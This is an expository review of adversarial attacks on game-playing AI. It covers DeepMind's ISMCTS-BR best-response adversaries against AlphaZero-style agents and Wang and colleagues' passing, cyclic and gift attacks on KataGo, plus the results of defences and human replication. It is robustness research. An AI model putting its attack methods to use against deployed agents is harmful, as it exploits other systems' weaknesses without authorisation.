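### Tree search against a known opponent

The method in the 2022 paper is ISMCTS-BR, where "BR" stands for best response and "ISMCTS" for information set Monte Carlo tree search. ISMCTS extends AlphaZero's kind of search to games with hidden information. An *information set* is a group of complete game histories that a player cannot tell apart. In poker, it would cover every hand the opponent might hold, given the player's own cards and the betting so far.

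The method resembles AlphaZero's training, except that the adversary plays one side, the frozen victim plays the other, and only the adversary learns. When the adversary has to move in information set $s$, it does the following:

1. It draws a complete history $h$ at random from $s$, giving more weight to histories that fit how the victim plays.
2. It walks down the search tree from $h$. At its own turns it picks moves with a formula like AlphaZero's. At the victim's turns it uses the victim's own policy.
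3. When it reaches a new position, its value network scores the position. If the game has ended, it uses the actual result.
4. It adds the score to the averages along the path and starts again from step 1.
5. After a set number of simulations, it uses the visit counts to choose a move.

After each game, the adversary's networks train on the results with the same loss function as AlphaZero.

The change at the victim's turns matters most. Suppose a move wins if the victim replies wrongly and loses if it replies correctly, and the victim replies wrongly 70% of the time. AlphaZero's ordinary search increasingly concentrates its simulations on the opponent's best reply, so the move's value falls towards −1. The adversary's search draws replies from the victim's policy instead, so it values the move at 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and will play it if no other move has a higher value.

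### Sampling the hidden cards

For step 1, the adversary needs the exact probability of each hidden history. Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(h \mid s) = \frac{c(h)\,\pi_\nu(h)}{\sum_{h' \in s} c(h')\,\pi_\nu(h')},$$

where $c(h)$ is the probability of the deal and any other chance events in $h$, and $\pi_\nu(h)$ is the product of the victim's probabilities for the moves it made. The adversary's own moves cancel out because they are the same in every history in $s$. Local best response, the earlier poker method, tracks the victim's possible hands in the same way.

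Earlier versions of this search did not sample from these probabilities, and they do not converge to an exact best response however long they run. The earlier example of two equally likely hands shows why. The victim bets 90% of the time with the strong one and 30% with the weak one. It has now bet 4 chips into a pot of 4, and the adversary can beat only the weak hand. If the search ignores the bet and samples both hands equally, calling seems to be worth

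$$0.5 \times 8 - 0.5 \times 4 = 2.$$

After a bet, the strong hand is three times as likely as the weak one. Calling has an expected value of 0.25 × 8 − 0.75 × 4 = −1, so the adversary should fold.

The calculation is practical only if the probabilities of all the victim's possible hidden states fit in memory. They fit easily in Texas hold'em, which has at most 1326 private hands, but not in games with vast numbers of hidden arrangements. In chess and Go nothing is hidden, so each information set contains a single history and step 1 is unnecessary.

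### Access to the victim

The adversary has to query the victim's policy during its search, which requires at least gray-box access. Timbers and colleagues suggest that an attacker who sees only the victim's actions could train a network to imitate them, or present the same situation to the victim many times and count how often it takes each action. A poor imitation makes the adversary weaker, but its score against the real victim is still a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

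In Go, the adversary's search modelled the victim with the victim's policy network alone, although the real victim ran 800 simulations before every move. This greatly reduced the computation needed. If the adversary also ran 800 simulations and each one passed through a single victim turn, modelling the victim's full search could require 640,000 evaluations by the victim's network for one adversary move, instead of 800.

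The shortcut also makes the adversary's model of its opponent inaccurate. The adversary's search may head for a trap that the policy network would fall into but that the full victim would avoid by looking ahead. The adversary can learn this only from the results of its games, which train its value network to score such positions lower.

### Checks against exact answers

Timbers and colleagues first tested the method on small games because researchers can calculate exact best responses in them. The opponents in the table's middle column choose moves at random. Those in the last column follow strategies from a poker-style equilibrium solver, which the team stopped after ten rounds so that the strategies still had weaknesses. Goofspiel is a bidding game with cards, and Scotland Yard is a board game in which detectives chase a hidden fugitive.

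| Game | Share of the exact best response's winnings, random opponent | Same, partly solved opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 98% | Not in this test |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards | 97% | 99.9% |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards | 95% | 95.7% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards | 97% | 99.5% |
| Scotland Yard, four small maps | 96% to 99% | 94.9% to 99.9% |
| Limit Texas hold'em | 90% | Not in this test |

The method also outperformed local best response when the latter's crude assumption that its opponent will call was wrong. Against a random player in limit hold'em, the learned adversary won 7960 mbb/h and local best response won 5690, compared with 8800 for the exact best response, with the results from both seats added together. Against a player who always calls, local best response did slightly better because its assumption was correct. It won 2310 and the learned adversary won 2270, out of a maximum of 2330.

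Another test in Leduc poker used two victims that are almost equally exploitable. One always folds and loses 1 chip per game to a best response. The other, a solver's strategy after seven rounds, loses 1.01. The adversary took longer to learn to exploit the solver's strategy, as expected with a more complicated opponent.

### A lower bound that misses most of the losses

No-limit hold'em was a harder test because nobody can calculate the exact best response. Timbers and colleagues attacked a reconstruction of Slumbot 2016, one of the programs that Lisý and Bowling had tested. Slumbot's developer supplied the original data files and chose the settings he thought best matched the original. The adversary could fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in, and it won 1259 mbb/h.

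A player who folds every hand loses only 750 mbb/h, so this was a heavy defeat. The margin also exceeded the 522 and 763 mbb/h that local best response had won when it was not set to wait for the later betting rounds. But local best response had won 4020 mbb/h with the same four actions when it only checked or called in the first two rounds. Timbers and colleagues attribute that higher figure to poker-specific tuning, which their general method did not use.

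If the reconstruction was about as exploitable as the original, the learned adversary found less than a third of the exploitability that a simple hand-tuned method had already found. A method that came within a few percent of the exact answer in small games can therefore miss most of a victim's weakness in a large one. The same could be true of the Go results, where no second method was available for comparison.

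### Chess and the lack of early wins

In the 2020 chess experiment, the adversary learned to beat a version of the AlphaZero-style agent saved after 50,000 training steps, but failed against every version from 100,000 steps onwards. The team thought it failed because an untrained adversary never beat these stronger versions, so it had no wins to learn from.

With this training method, an adversary that loses every game learns almost nothing about which moves are better. The result $z$ is always −1, so the value network minimises its error $(z - v)^2$ by predicting −1 for every position. The search then rates all moves as equally bad and distributes its visits roughly as the policy network recommended. Because the policy network is trained to match those visits, it learns to imitate its own recommendations.

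Adversaries were easier to train in the simulated robot games than in chess or Go, because even an untrained blocker occasionally beat the runner. Poker is easier still, because even a bad player wins some hands by luck and can learn that one play loses less than another.

The failure therefore shows where this method stopped working, but it is only weak evidence that the later chess agents were robust. The chess victim was also only modestly strong when measured against Stockfish, and any engine that could beat it in an ordinary match would have been a better approximate best response than the trained adversary.

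The 2022 paper includes no attack on an AlphaZero-style chess agent. Its only chess result is against a player that moves at random, where the adversary's average score was about 90% of the maximum, equivalent to 90 wins and 10 draws in 100 games, or 95 wins and 5 losses. A competent player would expect to win essentially every game against such an opponent. The same method scored 100% against random players in Go and Connect Four, so it seems to have had trouble with chess even without a strong victim.

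### Passing in a losing position

The 2020 adversary did much better in Go, where it beat the agent at every search setting the team tried. It won by leading the agent to pass when the agent was losing under computer scoring.

A game of Go ends when both players, in succession, pass instead of placing a stone. People then usually agree which stones are dead, meaning their owner could not save them from capture, and remove them before counting. Programs need a rule that requires no agreement. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (2013) describes the simplest method, which most Go programs used, as a variant of Chinese rules that counts each player's stones and the empty points they surround. The rules used to train agents such as AlphaZero treat every stone still on the board as alive. An empty area that touches stones of both colours belongs to neither player.

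The two ways of scoring can give opposite winners. In a made-up final position on a full board of 361 points, the victim has 110 stones around a connected area of 100 points, which includes three hopeless adversary stones. The adversary's other 71 stones surround 80 empty points elsewhere.

| Scoring | Victim | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Players agree that the three stones are dead | 210 | 151 |
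| Every stone on the board counts as alive | 110 | 154 |

Under the computer rules, the three stones keep 97 empty points from counting for the victim. The victim could still win by capturing the stones before the game ends. If it passes instead, the adversary can pass too and win at once.

The victim's search should have no trouble finding this, because the refutation is a single move. Three faults combined to hide it:

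- **The value network was confidently wrong.** It scored the position after the victim's pass as a win. AlphaZero gets no extra reward for winning by more points, so when several moves all seem to win, it has no reason to prefer playing on.
- **The policy network gave passing a low probability.** The search therefore had little reason to consider a pass as the opponent's reply, although that reply ends the game.
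- **The search was too shallow to correct either mistake.** It examined other replies, where the value network kept predicting a win.

AlphaZero's move-selection formula shows how long this could last. Suppose that after its own pass the victim considers 250 ordinary replies, each with a prior probability of about 0.004, while a pass has a prior of 0.0001. If all the replies otherwise look equally good, the search first tries the pass when its exploration bonus catches up with the others. After $N$ simulations through this position, this happens once

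$$0.0001 \ge \frac{0.004}{1 + N/250},$$

which requires $N = 9750$. A victim that runs 800 simulations for the whole move would never get that far. If it tried the pass even once, it would receive the real result of the game instead of an estimate, and its remaining simulations would soon concentrate on that reply.

The value network was probably trained on few positions of this kind. AlphaZero's self-play games start from an empty board and randomize moves mainly in the opening, so they cover a narrow range of late positions. Self-play also gives two copies of the agent little incentive to leave hopeless stones scattered around the board and then pass.

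### A real weakness or a quirk of the rules

A human Go player might reasonably say the victim had won, because it controlled more of the board and an ordinary opponent would have agreed to remove the dead stones. On this view, the adversary exploited a difference between two scoring conventions and learned nothing about how to beat the victim at Go.

The victim had trained under the same computer rules used in the attack, and its only objective was to win under them. Its value network misjudged the game it had learned, and the victim passed too early, losing from a position it could still have won. Self-play was supposed to remove this kind of failure, because a copy of the victim could have punished every premature pass by passing in reply.

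Both views are partly right. The agent makes a real error, and the exploit shows that tree search can fail to correct a network even when the correction is only one move away. But it is poor evidence that the agent also misjudges fights, captures or the safety of large groups. A developer could remove this weakness with a short rule about when the program may pass, without improving its network. The same dispute returned in 2022, when the first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, also won by getting the program to pass too early.

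### Two Go agents and two rankings

For the 2022 paper, Timbers and colleagues trained two AlphaZero-style Go agents that differed in how the value network learned. They trained *AlphaZero MSE* with the standard method, in which the network learns to predict the game's final result. They trained *AlphaZero TD25* with a 25-step temporal-difference error, so its network learned to match its own estimate from 25 moves later.

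TD25 won 76.75% of its games against MSE, a difference of 207 Elo points. Timbers and colleagues then trained an adversary against each agent, with the victim using 800 simulations per move throughout. These adversaries won roughly 40% of games against TD25 and about 20% against MSE. They conclude that MSE was less exploitable although it was the weaker player, and that a developer who compared the agents only in direct matches would pick the more vulnerable one.

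The training method might explain the difference between the two agents. A network that learns from its own later estimates can reinforce a mistake if it makes the same mistake 25 moves later, whereas a game's final result is always correct. Two agents are too few to test this explanation or rule out others.

The conclusion about exploitability has a bigger problem, because both adversaries lost more games than they won. An opponent that plays each colour equally often and wins a share $w$ of its games has an average payoff of $2w - 1$. This payoff is a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, but a negative bound is useless because exploitability is never negative. The table compares the adversaries with two opponents that needed no special training.

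| Opponent | Agent it plays | Win rate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary trained against MSE | MSE | About 20% | −0.60 |
| Adversary trained against TD25 | TD25 | About 40% | −0.20 |
| A copy of the same agent | Either | 50% | 0 |
| TD25 | MSE | 76.75% | 0.54 |

TD25 approximates a best response to MSE much better than the adversary trained for that purpose. Its wins show that MSE's exploitability is at least 0.54, while these experiments establish no lower bound above zero for TD25. Either agent could still be the more exploitable one.

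With the same amount of training, the attack made more progress against TD25, the stronger player, than against the weaker agent. This is evidence of how hard each agent is to exploit with this attack, not of its exploitability. It supports only a weaker form of the practical advice, that a direct match between two agents cannot show which one a learned adversary will exploit more easily.

### Giving the victim more search in stages

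Timbers and colleagues then made the early part of training easier. The adversary first trained against a victim that used a single simulation per move. It then moved on to victims that used 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800 simulations, keeping what it had learned at each stage.

Starting against a victim with almost no search addresses the problem that made the chess adversary fail, because such a victim makes more mistakes and loses some early games. It also suits the shortcut in the adversary's search, which models the victim as playing directly from its policy network. A victim with one simulation plays roughly that way. The model becomes less accurate as the victim searches more, but by then the adversary has a trained network to rely on.

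Timbers and colleagues report that win rates improved to "around 90%" after staged training, but they don't say in that sentence how many simulations the agent used. Because the figure comes shortly after results of 20% and 40% at 800 simulations, a reader could easily assume it also applies at 800. Wang and colleagues instead read the plotted results as 90% against the agent without search and 65% when it uses 800 simulations.

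The two statements are compatible if the 90% refers to the easiest setting. Wang and colleagues give a figure for each level of search, so 65%, not 90%, is the better-supported result against the victim at 800 simulations.

The adversary now won more games than it lost, with a 65% win rate and an average payoff of 0.30. Staged training exposed a weakness that direct training had missed, since the same method without stages had won no more than 40% of its games against either agent. Search gave the victim some protection, as Gleave had expected, but the victim still lost most of its games.

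The attack is less remarkable at the lower win rate of 65%. Wang and colleagues identify the victim as the agent that Timbers and colleagues call MSE. TD25 did better against that agent, winning 76.75% of games by playing ordinary strong Go. An adversary that won 90% against the full 800 simulations would have clearly outperformed TD25.

The 2022 paper reports win rates but does not describe its Go games, so the adversary may have used the passing trick from 2020, found a different weakness, or simply played well. It also does not report matches between the adversary and other opponents, which could have revealed a non-transitive result.

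### The cost of the attack

The adversaries trained for 100,000 learning steps, compared with 800,000 for a full AlphaZero run. Each step used 2048 positions, for a total of about 205 million. They also trained on much less hardware.

| | Chips playing games | Chips training the network |
|---|---|---|
| Each Go victim | 4000 third-generation TPUs | 16 second-generation TPUs |
| Each adversary | About 128 fourth-generation TPUs | 4 second-generation TPUs |

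The adversary used about 3% as many TPUs (Google's machine-learning chips) as its victim to play its games, but they were a newer type, and the paper gives no running times, so the total computation can't be worked out. The paper also doesn't specify whether the 100,000 steps covered all seven stages of the staged run. If each stage took that long, the adversary trained for 700,000 steps, almost as many as its victim.

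This budget was small for the laboratory that built AlphaZero but beyond the means of most outside researchers. No outsider could have repeated the attack anyway, because the victim agents were proprietary.

### How strong the victim was

The agent had never played a rated human or KataGo, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength indirectly. They used its published results against GnuGo and Pachi, two older Go programs with known approximate human rankings. They also traced a chain of results through several DeepMind programs to AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1.

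| Starting point | Estimated strength at 800 simulations |
|---|---|
| GnuGo | Around 300th in the world |
| Pachi with 100,000 simulations | Around 100th in the world |
| Pachi with 10,000 simulations | 32 rating points below the world's top player |
| AlphaGo Lee | Slightly stronger than Lee Sedol |

These estimates are rough. The agent was 1868 Elo points stronger than Pachi with 10,000 simulations, a gap that is hard to measure exactly because the stronger player wins virtually every game. Wang and colleagues had to guess Pachi's human rank at 100,000 simulations from its results at other settings. The AlphaGo comparison assumes that one second of computer thinking time is comparable to the two hours each player had in the match against Lee. Wang and colleagues describe the agent as at least as strong as a top-200 professional and possibly superhuman.

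Whatever its exact rank, the victim was far more capable than the simulated kicker that often missed an undefended goal, but it was still a restricted version of AlphaZero. The staged training stopped at 800 simulations per move. By Wang and colleagues' calculation, AlphaZero ran about 960,000 per move, 1200 times as many, in the matches that established its reputation. Raising the same agent from 800 to 16,000 simulations added 1040 Elo points, enough to beat the 800-simulation version in more than 99% of games.

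## The test on superhuman Go programs, November 2022 to 2026

In November 2022 Wang and colleagues published an attack on KataGo, a Go program that anyone can download. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and professional players use it to analyse their games. With enough search it is much stronger than any human, so mediocre play could not explain its losses, though it could have explained the robots' losses.

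### Inherited methods and new ones

The attack used the same threat model as the 2019 robot experiments. Wang and colleagues combined AlphaZero-style training with a search that uses the victim's policy network, as did Timbers and colleagues, who were working on the problem at the same time. Both methods need gray-box access, which outsiders could get to KataGo but not to DeepMind's private agents.

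Wang and colleagues also dealt better with the problem that had stopped the 2020 chess adversary, which learned nothing because it lost every game. Besides the winner, KataGo's network predicts which player will own each point at the end, and an adversary with the same design can learn to predict ownership even from games it loses. The adversary also started against early versions of KataGo, which the project keeps online, and moved to a later version once it was winning more than half its games. Its network needed about a fiftieth as much arithmetic as KataGo's to evaluate a position.

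### Passing too early

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one Nvidia V100 GPU, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won in much the same way as DeepMind's 2020 adversary, by getting KataGo to pass while hopeless stones still counted as alive.

In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and won the three games in which it did not pass. After its last move, it estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5% and predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, although it was one move from losing by 86 points. KataGo has optional settings that make it pass earlier to suit human opponents, but Wang and colleagues had turned them off.

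Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when every remaining legal move was inside its own completely secure territory. The adversary lost all 1000 games against the patched version. They repeated the attack on this version and produced a second adversary that won in a different way.

### Rings of stones

A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The second adversary, called the cyclic adversary, sets up a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones join up in a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, and its estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

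The table shows how often the cyclic adversary beat KataGo without the patch. The adversary ran 600 simulations per move throughout.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1000 | 100% |
| 4096 | 1000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 simulations. They put its rating at about 4500 with 512 simulations, compared with 3845 for the best human at the time. The result at 4096 simulations therefore shows that, at least in Go, an agent can be much better than people and still have weaknesses of this kind.

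Training the cyclic adversary took 2223 GPU-days, about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo and much more than the passing attack needed. Most of that computation went to running KataGo's own searches during practice games. The adversary trained on less than 2% as many games as KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of games against the patched program at 4096 simulations.

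Gleave correctly suspected in 2020 that self-play would leave such weaknesses in superhuman agents. KataGo had been public since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited either weakness before.

### Adding stones to ordinary positions

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for weaknesses without playing any games. They took positions from game records and added one or two stones that should make no difference, usually inside territory that one player already controlled. The extra stones had to leave a strong reference program's estimate of the chance of winning almost unchanged.

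Write $s$ for the original position, $s'$ for the altered one, $V$ for the reference program's estimate of the chance of winning, and $Q$ for its estimate after a particular move. If the program under attack plays $a$ in the first position and $a'$ in the second, the attack succeeds when

$$|Q(s,a) - V(s)| \le \eta_{\text{correct}} \quad \text{and} \quad |Q(s',a') - V(s')| \ge \eta_{\text{adv}}.$$

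The program plays a good move before the change and a bad one after it. By adding two stones, Lan and colleagues could make KataGo play a losing move in 58% of the AlphaGo Zero self-play games they used, even when it ran 50 simulations. They showed examples to amateur players, who confirmed that 90% of the moves were obviously bad.

Wang and colleagues consider this setting unrealistic. KataGo's network also takes the recent moves as input, so the added stones make it look as if KataGo had just chosen a poor move. An attacker who could place the opponent's stones would have easier ways to win, such as making the opponent resign.

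Lan and colleagues objected that the passing adversary wins only under computer scoring. This is a fair criticism of the passing attack, but it does not apply to the cyclic attack, in which the adversary captures its opponent's stones.

Lan and colleagues showed that a Go program can misjudge positions that are very close to ordinary ones. The cyclic adversary reaches misjudged positions by legal play, even though its opponent is free to play elsewhere.

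### How much search helped

A small amount of search was enough to stop the passing attack. When KataGo ran 8 simulations, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. It recovered to 88% if the adversary also simulated KataGo's search, but dropped to 8% when KataGo ran 16 simulations, and the attack no longer worked at 32.

Search was much less effective against the cyclic attack. Increasing KataGo's search about 2400-fold, from 4096 simulations to ten million, lowered the adversary's win rate by 25 percentage points. Because only 50 games were played at ten million simulations, the true win rate there could be from about 58% to 84%. At that setting, KataGo needs over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

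Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, examined ten games KataGo had lost with 1600 simulations and found the last position in each where it could still have won. Given 500,000 simulations, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions. Wang and colleagues then took five games it had lost with a million simulations and gave it a billion in the decisive position of each, but it chose a losing move every time.

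The adversary had partly adapted to search. By the end of its training, it had practised against opponents running up to 131,072 simulations and had learned to set deeper traps. In its games against KataGo at ten million simulations, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to avoid it, compared with 6.4 moves in games between an older adversary and KataGo at 1,600 simulations.

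Eight moves is not very far for a selective search to look ahead, so KataGo's search probably repeats the network's mistakes instead of correcting them. This possibility had been open since 2020, but no experiment had shown how much search a program could do and still make such a mistake.

Gleave correctly expected search to make an attack much harder, since it increased the resources needed and lowered the win rate. But he was wrong to predict that an adversary would hardly ever win at superhuman settings.

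### Losing to beginners

The adversaries played badly against anyone but KataGo. A novice on the team beat both of them, winning the two published games against the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The cyclic adversary then played over 2300 games in a month on KGS, a public Go server, and was ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

The old program GnuGo plays at 10 to 11 kyu, and by Wang and colleagues' estimate it is about 2070 Elo points below Lee Sedol. The adversary is weaker than GnuGo, and KataGo is stronger than Lee. Elo ratings give a player who is 2000 points behind a chance of

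$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{2000/400}} \approx 0.00001,$$

or one win in 100,000 games. The adversary won 97 games in every 100 against KataGo at 4096 simulations.

The comparison with humans puts the adversaries at a slight disadvantage, because their search predicted a human's replies as if the human were KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much, since attacks on one version of KataGo often failed even against other versions.

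They present this as evidence against the view that Go becomes mostly transitive as players improve. It refutes that view if the opponents can be of any strength. But Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning top is about players of similar strength, so it may still describe contests between ordinary strong players.

### Whether stronger versions cost more to attack

If weaknesses fade as a program improves, attackers should need more training to beat later versions. Very crude attacks show some sign of this. Playing random moves around the edge of the board won every game against a KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through its training, when KataGo played without search. Against the newest network, the same attack won at most 45% of games.

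Trained adversaries show no such simple trend. An adversary that beat the newest network also did well against the version from a quarter of the way through training, but poorly against a much earlier and weaker one. Wang and colleagues conclude that different versions have their own weaknesses.

To settle the question, someone would have to train a new adversary against each of a series of versions and compare how much training each adversary needed. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. KataGo's networks since December 2022 are poorly suited to it because they have also trained against the cyclic attack, so an adversary might need more training for that reason and not because the networks are stronger.

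### Stopping one attack but not the next

The rule against early passing made KataGo vulnerable in seki, standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones. The right move is to pass, but the patched program was not allowed to, so it lost stones. Wang and colleagues discovered this when another adversary learned to set up seki. That adversary consistently beat the patched program but lost to the original.

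KataGo's developers responded to the cyclic attack by training KataGo against it. From mid-December 2022 they started 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original cyclic adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo running 32 simulations. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1155 GPU-days, and it started winning again.

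Several of the same researchers continued the contest in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024). The table combines that paper's results with earlier ones from Wang and colleagues and one from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's simulations | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original cyclic | 32 | 0% |
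| May 2023 | Cyclic, trained further | 4096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, trained further | 4096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Same adversary | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, trained further | 65,536 | 56% |

The *gift* adversary uses a new attack that doesn't involve rings. It gets KataGo to give away two stones where KataGo would normally capture one back. Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position, and the adversary arranges the board so that this rule blocks the recapture and one of its dead groups comes back to life. The attack works even though KataGo's network has an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule. Extra search helps more against the gift attack than against the cyclic ones, presumably because the loss comes so soon after the mistake.

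KataGo's developers had mixed only a small number of attack positions into normal training, to avoid making the program worse at ordinary Go. Tseng and colleagues trained more heavily against attacks. In each of nine rounds, they trained the victim against the latest adversary in 18% of its games, then trained the adversary to beat the new victim. The victim quickly learned to win over 95% of games against each round's adversary when it ran 256 simulations. The final adversary used about a quarter as much computation in training as the victim, but still won 42% of games against the final victim when the victim ran 65,536 simulations.

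They also trained a separate adversary that had never played the earlier victims. It won 81% of games at 512 simulations with less than 5% of the victim's computation, but only 4% at 4096, and further training did not help. The defence therefore helped, particularly when combined with search.

Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring, which varied in size, position and especially the adversary's group inside it. A person who understands the trick can handle all the versions about equally well, but the networks seem to learn them one at a time. Rings rarely matter in normal self-play, so it does little to teach the networks a general rule about them, and there are far too many versions to cover with examples.

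The same thing happened to the robot runner in 2019, and it would be expected from Gleave's argument that self-play cannot cover everything. In every published test in Go, training against a few known opponents has failed to make a top program safe. Tseng and colleagues still think a large enough collection of attacks might work. The obstacle is the computation needed to find them. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the victims.

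### How senseless the winning play looked

The passing adversary's play is close to nonsense, as the earlier robots that won by lying on the ground might have suggested. It secures one corner and leaves doomed stones all over the rest of the board. The cyclic adversary also starts badly. In a typical game that Pelrine analysed, KataGo's estimated win probability was over 90% before the tenth move.

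But the cyclic adversary's later moves follow a plan. Wang and colleagues tested whether any strange play would beat KataGo, much as Gleave and colleagues had tested random and motionless robots. They wrote simple programs that played at random, filled the edge of the board, followed a spiral or mirrored the opponent's moves. These programs almost never beat the patched KataGo, even when it played without search.

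The prediction was therefore about half right. The adversary plays poorly by normal standards, and an expert would beat it easily, but someone looking at the finished game can see its strategy.

Wang and colleagues also came closer to finding the cause inside the network than anyone had with the robots. They compared pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The network's activations stayed similar until layer 26, where a few channels suddenly diverged. Training against the attack changed the same channels. These results suggest that the error is fairly localised, though they do not explain what the channels compute.

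### An exploit that people could learn

The 2020 debate did not cover whether a person could copy an adversary's strategy. Pelrine learned the cyclic attack by studying game records and then used it without computer help. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available, a version of KataGo that the team had not set up. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another strong program, when each ran 100,000 simulations per move.

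He won even after giving the KGS bot nine handicap stones, or nine extra moves at the start of the game. A human professional with that advantage would almost certainly beat any opponent, human or machine.

Dota 2 players found exploits by hand in 2017, through over a thousand games of trial and error. In Go, a learning program found the weakness, and people then learned to exploit it themselves. An attacker who knows the method needs neither gray-box access nor millions of practice games.

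The attack also worked on programs the adversary had not trained against. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, at settings where the best humans almost never win. These rates are low partly because its search predicted the moves KataGo would play, and the other programs often played different ones. People adapt better, and they have used the ring attack to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

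The weakness in all these programs probably has the same cause. They use convolutional networks, which process the board in small overlapping patches, so one suspicion was that they evaluate a group's safety locally and fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached about the level of the best humans at 32,768 simulations and won two of three games against professionals. A cyclic adversary trained against it still won 78% of games at 65,536 simulations.

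That leaves self-play as a likely cause, although the cause could also be deep learning in general. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would withstand the attacks.

### KataGo in 2026

KataGo is still improving. By July 2026 volunteers had contributed over 95 million training games, and the project's website lists a new strongest network from April 2026. KataGo has since released transformer networks too, as AI Sensei announced in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. There seem to be no published tests of any of these networks against cyclic attacks. The transformer experiment of 2024 gives little reason to expect that switching to transformers alone will fix the problem.

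The ratings on KataGo's website don't settle this either. They come from games between KataGo's own networks, which are trained to play well, not specifically to build rings. According to the website, the ratings may be slightly inflated for this reason.

A match in July 2026 gives some idea of how strong KataGo is against ordinary good play. 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one. Shin had a two-stone handicap. He also had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). In the second game he aimed to protect his early lead and keep the board simple.

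The best human in the world therefore needed a two-stone head start to win by good play, while Pelrine had won after giving the program nine stones. The two versions of KataGo ran on different settings, and the newer one had trained against the ring, so the comparison is only rough. Even so, it shows that a program's results against strong players are weak evidence of how it performs at its worst.

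### Chess, shogi, Stratego and poker

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. The best check would be a similar attack on a top program for another game, but by late 2026 nobody appears to have published a successful one against a chess, shogi or Stratego program. In poker, the closest result is still the adversary that Timbers and colleagues trained against Slumbot, a program whose strategy came from a simplified version of the game.

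The only known attempt to attack an AlphaZero-style chess agent, made by DeepMind in 2020, failed against all but an early version. It did not use KataGo's method of learning from lost games, so a modern attack might do better.

Board size could also matter. The cyclic adversary won only on Go boards of at least 12 × 12 points, where there is room for a large ring, and a chessboard is smaller, with 64 squares. But the gift attack needs only a small area, and Lan and colleagues found positions that fooled a program in half of their tests on NoGo, a related game in which captures are illegal. Neither result is much evidence about chess, where the pieces move and a program can often calculate the consequences of a mistake exactly.

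Attacks on Stratego and poker programs would test a different explanation, that self-play is the main problem. The strongest programs for these games train with methods that aim for a Nash equilibrium, and Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues suggest that such methods may leave fewer weaknesses than ordinary self-play. If an attack like the one on KataGo failed against DeepNash, DeepMind's Stratego program, that would support this explanation. Stratego is large enough for a fair test, since its tree of possible games is about 10<sup>175</sup> times the size of Go's.
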